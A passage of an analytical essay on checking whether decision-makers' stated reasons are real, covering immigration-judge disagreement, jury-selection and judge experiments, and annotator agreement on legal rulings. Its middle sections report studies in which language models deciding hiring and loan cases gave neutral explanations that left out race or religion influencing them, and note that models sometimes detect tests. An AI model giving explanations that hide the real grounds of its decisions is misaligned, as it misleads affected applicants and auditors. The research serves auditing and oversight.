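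The disparity estimates depend on several assumptions. The main ones are:

- Every eligible judge had some chance of receiving the case.
- Once the recorded facts are taken into account, assignment is unrelated to how the judges would decide.
- Judges would treat a colleague's cases as they treat their own.
- Cases with the same recorded facts don't differ systematically in their unrecorded ones.

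To narrow the limits on agreement, Auerbach and Sobel also assume that judges decide independently once they have seen all the evidence, and that unrecorded evidence that makes one judge more likely to grant a claim doesn't make another less likely to. Under these assumptions, judges agree at least as often as they would if their decisions were unrelated in cases with the same recorded facts.

The assumption about unrecorded evidence is the most doubtful, because judges may disagree about what a piece of evidence means. One judge may see late filing as a sign of trauma and another as a sign of lying. If such conflicts are common, judges could agree less often than the method allows.

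How much higher agreement might be depends on α, which can't be estimated from the data. α measures how much the unrecorded evidence increases agreement between judges, relative to how much the recorded facts do. At α = 0 the unrecorded evidence adds nothing, and at α = 1 it adds as much as the recorded facts. Auerbach and Sobel consider α = 1 a more than reasonable assumption, because the records contain facts such as nationality and filing date but nothing about the merits of a claim.

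### American courts from 2007 to 2014

Auerbach and Sobel applied the method to asylum applications filed between May 2007 and September 2014. They included only people who had applied before their case reached a judge, because others may have decided whether to apply after learning who their judge was. They linked each result to the first judge assigned, since that judge could influence the rest of the case. The alternates were judges with hearings in the same court on the same day. The final sample had 92,218 cases in the 16 busiest courts.

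Average agreement depended on the assumption about unrecorded evidence:

| Effect of the unrecorded evidence | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Pushes decisions as far apart as the limits allow | 62.7% |
| None (α = 0) | 73% |
| As strong as the recorded facts (α = 1) | 78.2% |
| Three times as strong (α = 3) | 85.9% |
| Brings decisions as close together as the limits allow | 88.4% |

They compare the 78.2% figure to a case that seven out of eight judges would decide the same way. Two judges picked at random from the eight would agree 75% of the time.

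The largest disparities were in New York, which handled about a third of all cases and granted 55.8% of them. Among its 20 busiest judges, three granted asylum at least 22 points less often than the court as a whole, and four at least 22 points more often. After the adjustment for caseloads, six judges still stood out with a D₃ above 0.3, while most of the others had one around 0.18. In Los Angeles, which granted only 8.8% of claims, D₃ was below 0.1 for each of the 20 busiest judges.

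Auerbach and Sobel conclude that the "blanket condemnation" of immigration judges as partial is largely unsubstantiated, and they show that a few extreme judges can make a whole court look more arbitrary than it is. But at 78.2% agreement, more than one applicant in five would get a different result from another eligible judge. In New York, the figure would be about two in five if the unrecorded evidence adds nothing. Those rates are high, given that a wrong refusal can send someone back to be tortured or killed.

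The results also don't directly refute *Refugee Roulette*, whose court data came from 2000 to 2004. The new study counts every case that didn't end in asylum as "not granted", but judges denied only 10.3% of the cases, while 60.1% ended in another way, such as withdrawal or administrative closure. If one judge would have denied a claim and another would have closed the case without deciding it, the study counts them as agreeing. Including these cases accounts for a judge's influence on whether people withdraw, but it means the agreement isn't only about who deserves asylum.

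### When every judge makes the same mistake

High agreement can also reflect a low grant rate. Atlanta's judges granted 1.7% of claims. If they had picked those claims at random, two judges would still have agreed 96.6% of the time, because both would have refused almost everyone. Atlanta's applicants may have had unusually weak claims, or its judges may all have been too strict. Comparing those judges with one another can't show which.

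Auerbach and Sobel avoid comparing courts because courts may receive different kinds of cases. This is sensible, but it leaves out some of the most worrying gaps. In the data for *Refugee Roulette*, Chinese applicants won 76% of their cases in Orlando and 7% in Atlanta.

A disparity between judges with comparable cases is therefore evidence that they would decide some cases differently, but not that the stricter judge is wrong. Both may have acted within the discretion that the law allows. TRAC, a research centre that regularly publishes these disparities, accepts in *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* that decisions naturally vary with the merits of each case. The absence of a disparity does not show that decisions are fair either, because, as Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge, comparing people with their peers misses a bias that all of them share.

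Asking several judges to decide the same file would measure agreement directly. Zambrano reports that recruiting judges for such an experiment has proved impractical, partly because they tend to be offended by the suggestion that they are inconsistent. Auerbach and Sobel add that test cases may not resemble real ones and that people may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Even a successful experiment would not show which judges were right.

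The problem becomes worse when one program replaces many judges, because there are no other judges' decisions to compare with the program's. A consistent error like Robodebt's would produce no disparity between decision-makers.

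## Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Robodebt's error came to light when lawyers compared the calculation behind the debts with the statute. This kind of check works only if the calculation or reason being examined is the one that produced the decision. Officials and language models can both state reasons other than the ones they acted on. This is the strongest objection to assessing reasons, and experiments on both people and machines support it.

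### Removing jurors under *Batson*

American trial lawyers may remove some prospective jurors without giving a reason, which is called a peremptory challenge. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor had removed all four Black people from the jury pool at a Black man's trial. The US Supreme Court held that lawyers may not remove jurors because of race, and set out a procedure that resembles a disparate impact claim:

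1. The other side points to evidence that race influenced a challenge.
2. The lawyer who made the challenge gives a race-neutral reason for it.
3. The judge decides whether the lawyer really removed the juror because of race.

The procedure depends on judges being able to tell a real reason from an excuse. Morrison points out in *Negotiating peremptory challenges* that the reason given at the second step doesn't have to be "persuasive, or even plausible".

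Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, tested the assumption that stated reasons are the real ones on college students, advanced law students and practising lawyers. Each participant played the prosecutor of a Black defendant in a robbery and assault case that relied on DNA evidence, and could use their last challenge to exclude one of two prospective jurors. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other was sceptical of statistics. A prosecutor might reasonably worry about either. For some participants the journalist was Black and the sceptic White, and for the others the reverse.

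| Prospective juror | Removed when Black | Removed when White |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 77% | 53% |
| Sceptic | 47% | 23% |

Participants chose which of two jurors to remove: a journalist familiar with police misconduct or someone sceptical of statistics. Either juror was 24 percentage points more likely to be removed if Black, yet 96% of participants gave one of these traits as their main reason. So for at least 20 in every 100 participants, race would have changed the choice, but the main reason they gave was race-neutral.

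The participants' reasons were incomplete rather than simply false. They removed the journalist more than half the time even when he was White, so his articles probably did worry them. Nobody could have known from a single answer that the reasons were incomplete, but Sommers's *On Race, Judgment, and Ideology* (2007) describes how the participants' priorities changed with the jurors' race. They stressed the journalist's knowledge of police corruption when he was Black, and attitudes to science mattered more to them when the sceptic was Black.

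Some participants may have hidden the influence of race, and others may not have noticed it. Justice Thurgood Marshall had warned in *Batson* that unconscious racism could lead a prosecutor to see a Black juror as "sullen" or "distant". Real lawyers also have a motive to lie, because they want to win and would lose the challenge if they admitted that it was based on race. Sommers thinks this helps explain why judges reject so few challenges, and concludes that data from many decisions are more useful for detecting bias than any one person's denial.

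Peremptory challenges are an extreme case, since the lawyer needs no good reason. An official who refuses a benefit must find a ground in the law and some support for it in the file. This requirement should make excuses harder to invent, but experiments on judges show that it doesn't rule them out.

### What judges leave out

In 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was a military leader who had supported forces that committed atrocities. He argued that he was guilty only if he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

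The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received a precedent that rejected this argument, and half received one that accepted it. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who had joined a reconciliation commission after the war, or a Serb who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The researchers considered his later conduct legally irrelevant. The judges had about an hour and wrote a short paragraph of reasons.

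Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with language models. Their main test gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 25 times in each of the four versions. These shares of decisions upholding the conviction follow from the differences they report, and include law students from a later experiment by Spamann and Klöhn:

| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
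|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Remorseful | Acquittal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unremorseful | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unremorseful | Acquittal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the judges upheld the conviction of the unremorseful man 93% of the time and of the remorseful man 56% of the time. None of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons, but 61% mentioned precedent, which had no significant effect on their decisions and, if anything, pushed them away from the outcome it supported. Their stated reasons therefore seem not to match what influenced their decisions on average.

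With only 31 judges, these percentages are rough. A judge might also have thought that remorse was evidence of what the defendant had intended, though none wrote this. In a different experiment, about a car accident, neither sympathy nor the law influenced the 61 judges. *Motivated Reasoning in the Field* cites another experiment in which cultural bias affected how law students and the public interpreted statutes, but not how judges and lawyers did. So hidden sympathy is a risk in human rulings, but nobody has shown that it affects most of them.

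Spamann and Klöhn used the written reasons to correct three judges' votes. These judges had voted to reverse the conviction, although their paragraphs argued for upholding it. Written reasons can therefore help readers find such mistakes, even if they don't reveal motives.

GPT-4o followed precedent, and sympathy had no significant effect on its decisions. Posner and Saran don't conclude that it was the better judge, partly because it decided as the students did. Its stated reasons also weren't always complete. When Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar would, the defendant's character did affect its answers. By their account, it was harsher on the remorseful man, but his character didn't appear in its reasons.

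Newer models gave mixed results. Llama 4 Scout showed a sympathy effect, Gemini 3 Pro did not, and GPT-4.1 showed it at only one of two randomness settings. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues because it received summaries of the longest documents. This is doubtful because they describe the cues as appearing only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

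They also see a problem with training a model on published rulings. If judges never write about sympathy, a model can't learn from their opinions to consider it openly. A model trained to match the judges' results as well as their prose might learn to let sympathy affect its decisions and leave it out of the reasons, as the judges did.

### How judges make a biased ruling look lawful

A judge who wants a particular result still has to give reasons that another lawyer will accept. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how serving Chinese judges do this. They first confirmed that legally irrelevant facts influenced the judges' decisions, then examined the reasons the judges gave. To suit the result, the judges varied how they interpreted legal standards and concepts, whether they applied a law, whether they found causation or foreseeability,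 and what they concluded from the same facts.

These techniques cover most of what an assessor would check in a justification. An official who dislikes a claimant could decide that "earns" includes one-off overtime, or that a clinic's letter proves little. An honest official might make the same judgments, so someone who reads only that ruling may find nothing wrong with it, especially if the test of reasonableness is lenient. Liu and Li conclude that their findings cast doubt on whether detailed reasons guarantee that judges are open and trustworthy.

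An unstated influence isn't always improper. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most had said in surveys that precedent mattered little to them. But Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found in *Precedents and Chinese Judges* that precedent seemed to influence their decisions significantly. Following earlier cases is a good way to treat people alike, so the rule against citing them seems more at fault than the judges.

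### Hiring models with neutral explanations

Language models can now write reasons for every decision, often as a "chain of thought", text that works through a problem before the answer. This text may not be an accurate record of how the model decided. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether it would reveal racial or gender bias in hiring.

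Researchers gave models real résumés with names that suggested different races and genders, and asked whether to interview each candidate. The models included GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

With simple prompts, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12% appeared in interview rates. Every significant gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men. The audit of 14 models, which gave one-word answers without reasons, found a similar pattern.

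Here, some of the models generated explanations, but these justified the decisions in neutral terms, such as experience and skills. The same thing happened when the researchers removed names and signalled race through membership of a college's alumni group, replacing Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White, with Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black. An employer who deleted names and read every explanation would have had no sign that race still mattered.

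These results also show that a simple audit can give false reassurance. A vendor might test a model with a short prompt, find no gap, and sell it to an employer whose longer prompt produces one.

### Searching for influences that models don't mention

Karvonen and Marks tested for two influences they already suspected, race and gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also searches for influences nobody has thought of. One language model reads a few applications and suggests concepts that might matter, such as religion or formal writing. It then rewrites each application in two versions, one that emphasises the concept and one that removes it, and the model under test makes a decision on each version.

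Let D⁺ be the pairs in which the model approves only the version with the concept, and D⁻ the pairs in which it approves only the version without it. The concept is an "unverbalized bias" if it meets two conditions:

- D⁺ and D⁻ differ in size by more than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of concepts tested.
- The model's reasoning cites the concept as a justification in at most 30% of the pairs in D⁺ and D⁻ combined.

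The first condition shows that the concept influences decisions, and the second that the stated reasons usually leave it out. Merely repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it as a reason.

The team tested seven models on three tasks, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The method found the influence of gender and race that earlier researchers had identified by hand. It also found less obvious influences, including fluency in Spanish, proficiency in English and formal writing.

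In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 decided pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed within a pair, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it rejected one version because the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, but approved the other, with the same debts and income, on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed that concern. A loan officer who saw only one of these explanations might accept it.

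The 12.4% needs careful interpretation because not every changed decision was due to religion. Suppose 300 of the 2,500 pairs got different decisions, with 196 favouring the minority religion and 104 favouring the other version. The difference is 92, or about 3.7% of all pairs. But small changes in wording can tip a borderline decision in either direction, so many of the 300 might have changed for reasons unrelated to religion. In those cases, it was correct for the stated reasoning to leave religion out. There is strong evidence that religion influenced the model's decisions overall, but it doesn't show which applicants were affected.

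Many of the concepts did appear in the models' reasoning. Each cell in the results tables covers one model and one concept. Of the cells that don't report a hidden influence, 83% mark the concept as cited, and the other 17% mark it as having no significant effect or not having come up for that model. Reading a model's reasons is therefore useful. But the method also counts a concept as cited if the reasoning dismisses it as "not a factor". If a model's reasoning denied that religion mattered, religion could still influence the decision without being reported as a hidden influence.

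Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, whether or not it is wrong. Fluency in Spanish might be a good reason to interview someone for a job with Spanish-speaking customers, and in that case the fault would be leaving it out of the stated reasons. Some findings are also uncertain. About a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, and the software sometimes wrote odd applications, such as one from a Hindu named Miguel Garcia.

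### Writing the reasons first

One reply to this evidence is that Spamann and Klöhn's judges explained a decision they had already made. If judges have to write their reasons before deciding, the writing might change their minds.

Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested this on 145 serving judges in China. Three men on a motorcycle had robbed a woman, who chased them in her car, hit the motorcycle and caused one man's death. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or committed manslaughter, and to choose a sentence. Some also read that she was a corrupt official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which another court would deal with separately. Some judges decided immediately, some wrote their reasons first, and some had to wait for a minute. These are the average sentences, in years:

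| Procedure | Told about the bribe | Not told | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided directly | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Waited one minute | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons first seems to have removed most of the effect of the bribe. Waiting worked about as well, which suggests that writing helps mainly because it makes judges think. Judges who wrote first were also less confident in their decisions (64.4% on average, compared with 71.6%).

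A second case tested whether writing reasons made judges ignore information in general. The defendant was a thief, and some judges learned that he had recently left prison after an earlier theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. Those judges gave sentences about a year longer, whether or not they wrote reasons first. Writing reasons seems to have reduced the influence of an irrelevant fact but not that of a relevant one.

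However, the groups were small, with only 51 judges deciding the first case directly, and the evidence that writing reduced the effect of the bribe fell just short of the usual standard of significance. Writing also had no clear effect on whether judges convicted the woman. A later study, *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025), gives some support. It examined cases in which formal law and justice conflict, and Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial decision making* reports that judges who had to give written justifications kept closer to the formal law. That effect is less welcome when it prevents mercy than when it prevents prejudice.

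The benefit doesn't seem to carry over to language models. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, created 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and 4,000 variants with languages, hobbies, clubs and volunteering that suggested a candidate's ethnicity and gender. They tested 18 models with and without an instruction to write a two- or three-sentence explanation before the verdict. The explanations did not reliably reduce disparities, and for some models and settings they increased them. Having to write gives a judge time to doubt a first impression, but writing a few extra sentences may not do the same for a model.

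### A court where the reasons come last

The order of writing and deciding has become a practical question in Shenzhen, in southern China, where courts use a language model to help write judgments. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, call this arguably the first systematic use of its kind in the world. In their account, the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment.

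Nevada's tool drafts the result as well as the reasons, while in Shenzhen the judge chooses the result before the model drafts reasons for it. A Shenzhen judge therefore can't simply approve a result that software proposed. But the model has no access to the judge's reasons for choosing that result, so its draft can only be an argument for the decision, not an account of what led to it. Any accurate statement of those reasons has to come from the judge's revisions.

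This could be harmful, as a follow-up to the self-defence experiment suggests. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) found that delegating the writing, as American judges often do to their law clerks, reinforced bias. Judges sometimes change their decision after finding that the opinion they had in mind "won't write". A judge loses that warning by delegating to a model that can produce a fluent argument for either side.

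Liu and Li worry that the model's arguments will strengthen whatever the judge already believed, including mistakes. Their experiment with judges gave mixed evidence of this, so it remains a plausible risk. However good the models become, they expect judges to keep deciding cases and models to keep supplying arguments, because judges are still accountable for their decisions.

Courts have a strong incentive to keep using such systems. Shenzhen's courts resolved 31% more civil and commercial cases in the three months after the model's introduction, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the city's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, up from 495 the year before, and that dozens more Chinese cities will adopt the system. At 744 cases a year, a judge handles about three every working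 day, which leaves little time to reconsider a well-written draft.

A court could keep much of the saving and reduce the risk by having the judge write down the main reasons before the model writes anything. It could also ask the model for the best argument against the judge's decision. Neither step would guarantee honesty, but a record of the judge's reasons would let a later reader see what the model had added.

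### When a good reason is enough

Another reply is that motives often don't matter. An official may dislike a claimant who earned £2,300 in a month, but if the legal limit is £2,000, a kinder official would have had to refuse the claim too.

This reply is convincing when the law allows only one result, but much weaker when the law leaves a choice, because the hidden influence may then determine which acceptable reason is used. A prosecutor could validly remove either the journalist or the sceptic, and that freedom allowed race to affect the choice. Both reasons would pass any test of whether they were good enough, and Black jurors would still be removed more often.

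A decider can also discriminate by applying a valid reason to some people and not others. If an official enforces the £2,000 limit strictly against one group and overlooks it for another, each refusal has a sound justification. The unfairness can be seen only by comparing the refusals with the grants.

Consistency tests can help with this. If a prosecutor removes a journalist who knows about police misconduct instead of a juror who doubts statistics, and says the journalist's knowledge matters more, later cases can be checked against that ranking. If the prosecutor reverses it when the sceptic is Black, the two stated reasons conflict. Sommers and Norton's participants each made only one choice, so none of them contradicted themselves. A prosecutor's office makes hundreds, and an assessor with the records could look for reversals that correlate with jurors' race, so the stated reasons would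 be useful evidence even if nobody believed them.

### Testing a reason by changing the file

Counterfactual pairs test more directly whether a stated reason is the real one. An assessor can remove the stated ground from a file and see whether the decision changes, then restore it and see whether changing something the reasons don't mention affects the decision.

Suppose a language model decides applications for emergency hardship payments. It refuses a woman who lives in a hostel, and states that her savings of £3,000 are too high. An assessor runs three versions of her file 100 times each:

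| Version of the file | Refusals |
|---|---|
| £3,000 in savings, lives in a hostel | 90 |
| No savings, lives in a hostel | 85 |
| £3,000 in savings, lives in a rented flat | 30 |

Removing the savings barely changes the result, but changing the address changes it a great deal. The savings are therefore not the main reason for the refusal, even though the letter gives them as the reason. This matters even if the rules do bar anyone with more than £2,500. Her refusal would then be correct, but the model would be wrongly paying most people with the same savings who live in flats.

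The first and second versions test the reason the model gave, and the third looks for one it omitted. Arcuschin and colleagues mostly looked for omitted reasons. Both kinds of test are necessary because a stated reason can have some effect and still be only part of the explanation, as the journalist's articles were. Each version also needs to be run several times, since a single change in the decision might be due to chance.

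The test can mislead when a file contains two sufficient grounds. If the woman had also applied from abroad and the rules required residence, removing her savings should not change the result, even though the savings could still be a genuine reason. The assessor would have to remove the grounds separately and then together. Changing one fact can also imply changes to others. A hostel address may suggest that someone has no cooking facilities, which could affect how much help they need.

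The assessor also has to identify the right fact to change. Automated searches help, but the model that suggests concepts may omit the one that matters. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, as Vohra and Ravikiran found when they gave models identical applications side by side. An assessor should therefore present the altered files one at a time, mixed in with ordinary ones.

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can go further. Karvonen and Marks measured how models' internal activity differed between inputs that suggested different races or genders, then adjusted that activity to a neutral midpoint while the models judged job candidates. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. The adjustment also reduced the gaps caused by college names, although the researchers had derived it from unrelated, artificial examples. This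 is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the colleges and using it, which their explanations had not revealed. Most claimants and outside auditors lack this access, but an agency that runs its own copy of a model could have it.

Altering files takes less expertise than this and doesn't rely on feature attributions, which a developer can manipulate. It does require the original file and the same model version and instructions, because a few added details can matter a lot, as the hiring experiments show.

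Human decision-makers are much harder to test in this way. A judge who has already decided a case can't decide an altered version as if it were new. Researchers therefore show different versions to different people, which can reveal that sympathy influences judges in general but not whether it influenced a particular ruling. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review of such research, argues that researchers are likely to learn much about real courts only from experiments that are fairly realistic, and in particular that use real judges. An agency testing a language model can use the actual system and the claimant's actual file, and repeat the test as many times as it needs to.

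## Whether assessors can agree on what a justification says

An assessor who tests a stated reason by removing it from the file must first identify it. This is easy with a one-line refusal letter. In a long ruling, two careful readers may pick out different passages as the reason, or disagree about whether a passage interprets the law or applies it. If they often disagree, a comparison of reasons across thousands of rulings would partly reflect who read which ruling. Researchers have measured this disagreement by asking several people to label the same texts, all from cases decided by human judges.

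### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two annotators label in the same way. It can mislead, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Brena, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law*, provide a striking example. Two law students diagrammed the arguments in American tax rulings. Where a judge seemed to have skipped a step, a student could add it as an unstated conclusion. These are the results for 63 places where either student could have added one:

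| | Second student added a step | Second student did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student added a step | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| First student did not | 14 | 40 | 54 |
| Total | 16 | 47 | 63 |

The students agreed in 42 of the 63 places, or 67%. But the first student added a step in only 14% of places and the second in 25%. If their choices had been unrelated, they would still have agreed about 68% of the time, with both adding a step in about 4% of places and neither adding one in about 64%.

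Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.667 − 0.676) / (1 − 0.676) = −0.03

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The students therefore agreed very slightly less often than expected by chance. If each had added a step in half the places, the same 67% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.33.

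Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction using disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, alpha is −0.04. Alpha works with more than two annotators, and one version also works when annotators choose where each passage begins and ends. Its inventor, Klaus Krippendorff, considers 0.8 sufficient and values from 0.667 to 0.8 good enough for tentative conclusions. Researchers who use kappa are often more lenient and may call 0.65 "substantial".

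Neither statistic measures whether the labels are right. Two annotators who misread the law in the same way would agree perfectly.

### Seven sets of labelled rulings

Some researchers label each sentence in a ruling by its role. In *HKJudge*, Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled sentences in Hong Kong criminal judgments as facts, reasoning or results, with finer roles such as a party's assertion or reasoning from an earlier case. In *It Depends on the Task*, Sheth, Spanakis and van Dijck (2026) used only four roles for Dutch rulings: facts, submissions by the parties, reasoning and decision. Brena and colleagues also linked the passages they labelled into trees that show which passages support others.

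Other researchers label the type of argument. Habernal, Faber and colleagues (2023), in *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions*, studied the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European states. They used argument types from legal theory, such as arguments from a treaty's wording or from precedent, and also recorded who made each argument. Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, tested the Czech top courts' reputation for formalism, a narrow focus on legal text and procedure. A formalist judge would dismiss an appeal filed a day late, even if the person's lawyer had been in hospital, because the statute contains no exception.

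Two older projects used US Supreme Court opinions. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023) distinguished a "formal" style, which applies rules mechanically, from a "grand" style, which considers social and political consequences. *CuRIAM* (Kranzlein, Schneider and Tobia, 2023) labelled the ways justices write about language, such as quoting a definition or invoking a named rule of interpretation.

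| Source | Texts | Labels | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habernal and colleagues | 373 European human rights rulings, 15,205 passages | 16 argument types, 5 speakers | 6 law students | α in the 0.70s at first, then mostly in the 0.80s |
| Koref and colleagues | 272 Czech rulings, 9,183 paragraphs | 8 argument types; formalist or not | 4 law students | α from 0.20 to 0.95 for types; κ 0.65 for formalism |
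| Brena and colleagues | 42 US tax rulings | 5 roles, links, unstated steps | 2 law students | α from 0.45 to 0.88 for roles; κ −0.03 for unstated steps |
| Xuan and colleagues | 4,000 Hong Kong judgments, about 290,000 sentences | 26 roles | 10 graduate students | κ 0.8 |
| Sheth and colleagues | 100 Dutch rulings, 8,391 sentences | 4 roles | A law professor and a doctoral student | κ from 0.80 to 0.96 |
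| Thalken and colleagues | 2,748 US Supreme Court paragraphs | Formal, grand or neither | 4 law students | α 0.63 |
| Kranzlein and colleagues | Extracts from 32 US Supreme Court opinions | 10 uses of language about language | 4 law students | 0.67 on gamma, a related statistic |

These figures measure agreement among well-trained people, often on a small sample. After eleven rounds of practice and discussion, the Dutch annotators measured their agreement on 20 separate rulings, then each labelled half of the main set. In Hong Kong, only 10% of the sentences had more than one annotator. The work is also slow. Koref's team spent more than 1,000 hours on about 450 rulings, including those used for practice.

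### Which labels people agree on

Trained readers can usually agree on whether a sentence states a fact, gives the court's reasoning or announces the result, as the Dutch and Hong Kong figures show. In the tax rulings, alpha was 0.88 for background facts and 0.72 for conclusions, but lower for rules (0.61), analysis that applies them (0.57) and the history of the proceedings (0.45).

The type of argument is harder to agree on, but how much harder depends on the type. Koref and colleagues report alpha separately for the two parts of their project:

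| What the argument relies on | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier cases | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Legal scholarship | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| History of the law | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Principles and values | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Purpose of the rule | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Wording | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| The rule's place in the legal system | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Practical consequences | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The two types at the top are easy to recognise because they usually come with a citation. To recognise an argument from practical consequences, the reader has to decide whether the judge mentioned a consequence as a reason or just in passing. Kranzlein and colleagues found a similar contrast. They scored each annotator against the others with F1, which falls when an annotator misses passages or marks wrong ones. Scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 for references to legal sources, but the three annotators with a score for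 named rules of interpretation got between 0.18 and 0.35. They attribute the low scores mainly to the rarity of such rules and a gap in training. Koref's team tried better definitions, more examples and flowcharts, but these helped only modestly with the three worst types, and the team concluded that the concepts themselves are too vague.

Low agreement also weakens the conclusions researchers can draw from the labels. Koref and colleagues challenge the Czech courts' reputation partly because only 108 of the 1,913 arguments they found were arguments from wording. Annotators often disagreed about what counts as such an argument, so this count is unreliable. The finding that the courts rely heavily on earlier cases, based on 707 arguments, is much more reliable.

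The high alpha in the European human rights study doesn't contradict this pattern, because it combines all the types. One label, for applying the law to the case, covers 57% of the passages. Only ten passages argue from a treaty's wording, and five from its place in the legal system. Annotators could disagree about all 15 with hardly any effect on the overall alpha.

Agreement was worst on how the parts of an argument fit together. In the tax rulings, kappa for direct links between passages was between 0.02 and 0.12 when each passage had to match exactly one passage chosen by the other student. It rose to 0.36 when the researchers grouped overlapping passages with the same label, and to about 0.59 when they counted two passages as connected if one supported the other through any number of steps. The students often agreed on where an argument started and ended but not on the steps in between.

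This is a problem for anyone checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In the earlier example of a benefits refusal, the decision depended on interpreting "earns" to include overtime pay, a step that a short letter could easily omit. The law students did no better than chance at finding gaps of this kind. However, the evidence comes from only two students and ten rulings, and tax judges may omit steps that their usual readers can fill in.

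### Two experts and forty human rights cases

An assessor also has to decide which facts matter to a result. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023) introduces RAVE, a dataset for studying how far experts agree about this. Two specialists in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each right that an applicant said a state had violated, they predicted the Court's decision and highlighted the words that supported their prediction.

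This gave 76 pairs of a case and a right. The average kappa was 0.24, and the highest was 0.56. For 25 of the pairs it was 0.2 or lower. The researchers then looked for features of the cases that might explain the disagreement:

| Feature | Average kappa with it | Average kappa without it |
|---|---|---|
| The Court's database omitted the claim | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| The claim concerned a fair trial | 0.15 | 0.26 |
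| The Court's own judges had disagreed | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| The Court had listed the case as important | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The experts had asked for more detail about the claims. The database tends to omit an applicant's secondary claims. The researchers restored them, but the experts didn't know which claims were secondary. The right to a fair trial also has several parts, and the experts didn't know which was in dispute. An expert who thought the complaint was about delay might highlight dates, while one who thought it was about a biased judge might highlight the judge's remarks. Agreement was also lower when the description of the facts was longer.

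The experts agreed more on cases that had divided the judges, which is the opposite of what we would expect if difficult law were the main cause of disagreement, though perhaps later rulings had settled the law. The paper also examined whether experts who predicted different outcomes highlighted different facts, but it describes its coding of this variable inconsistently, so the result is hard to interpret.

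A kappa of 0.24 may exaggerate the disagreement. The researchers compared individual words, so two experts who highlighted different sentences about the same event would count as disagreeing. Experts could also have highlighted the same sentence for opposite reasons, which would count as agreement. Xu and colleagues suggest asking experts to explain their choices in their own words. This would help with both problems, but the answers would be harder to compare.

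### Error or legitimate difference

Some disagreements are plainly mistakes. One of Kranzlein's annotators marked the word "interpretation" as a comment on language in one sentence and missed a similar use three sentences later. Software makes mistakes too. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, checked a 2019 dataset of European human rights cases and found that only 1,143 of the 5,263 labelled as having no violation belonged in that category. The Court had declared most of the others inadmissible, so it had never decided whether there was a violation.

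Other disagreements come from unclear instructions, as many in RAVE seem to, and clearer instructions should reduce them. More information about the claim would probably have brought the two experts closer to agreement without changing either one's view of the law.

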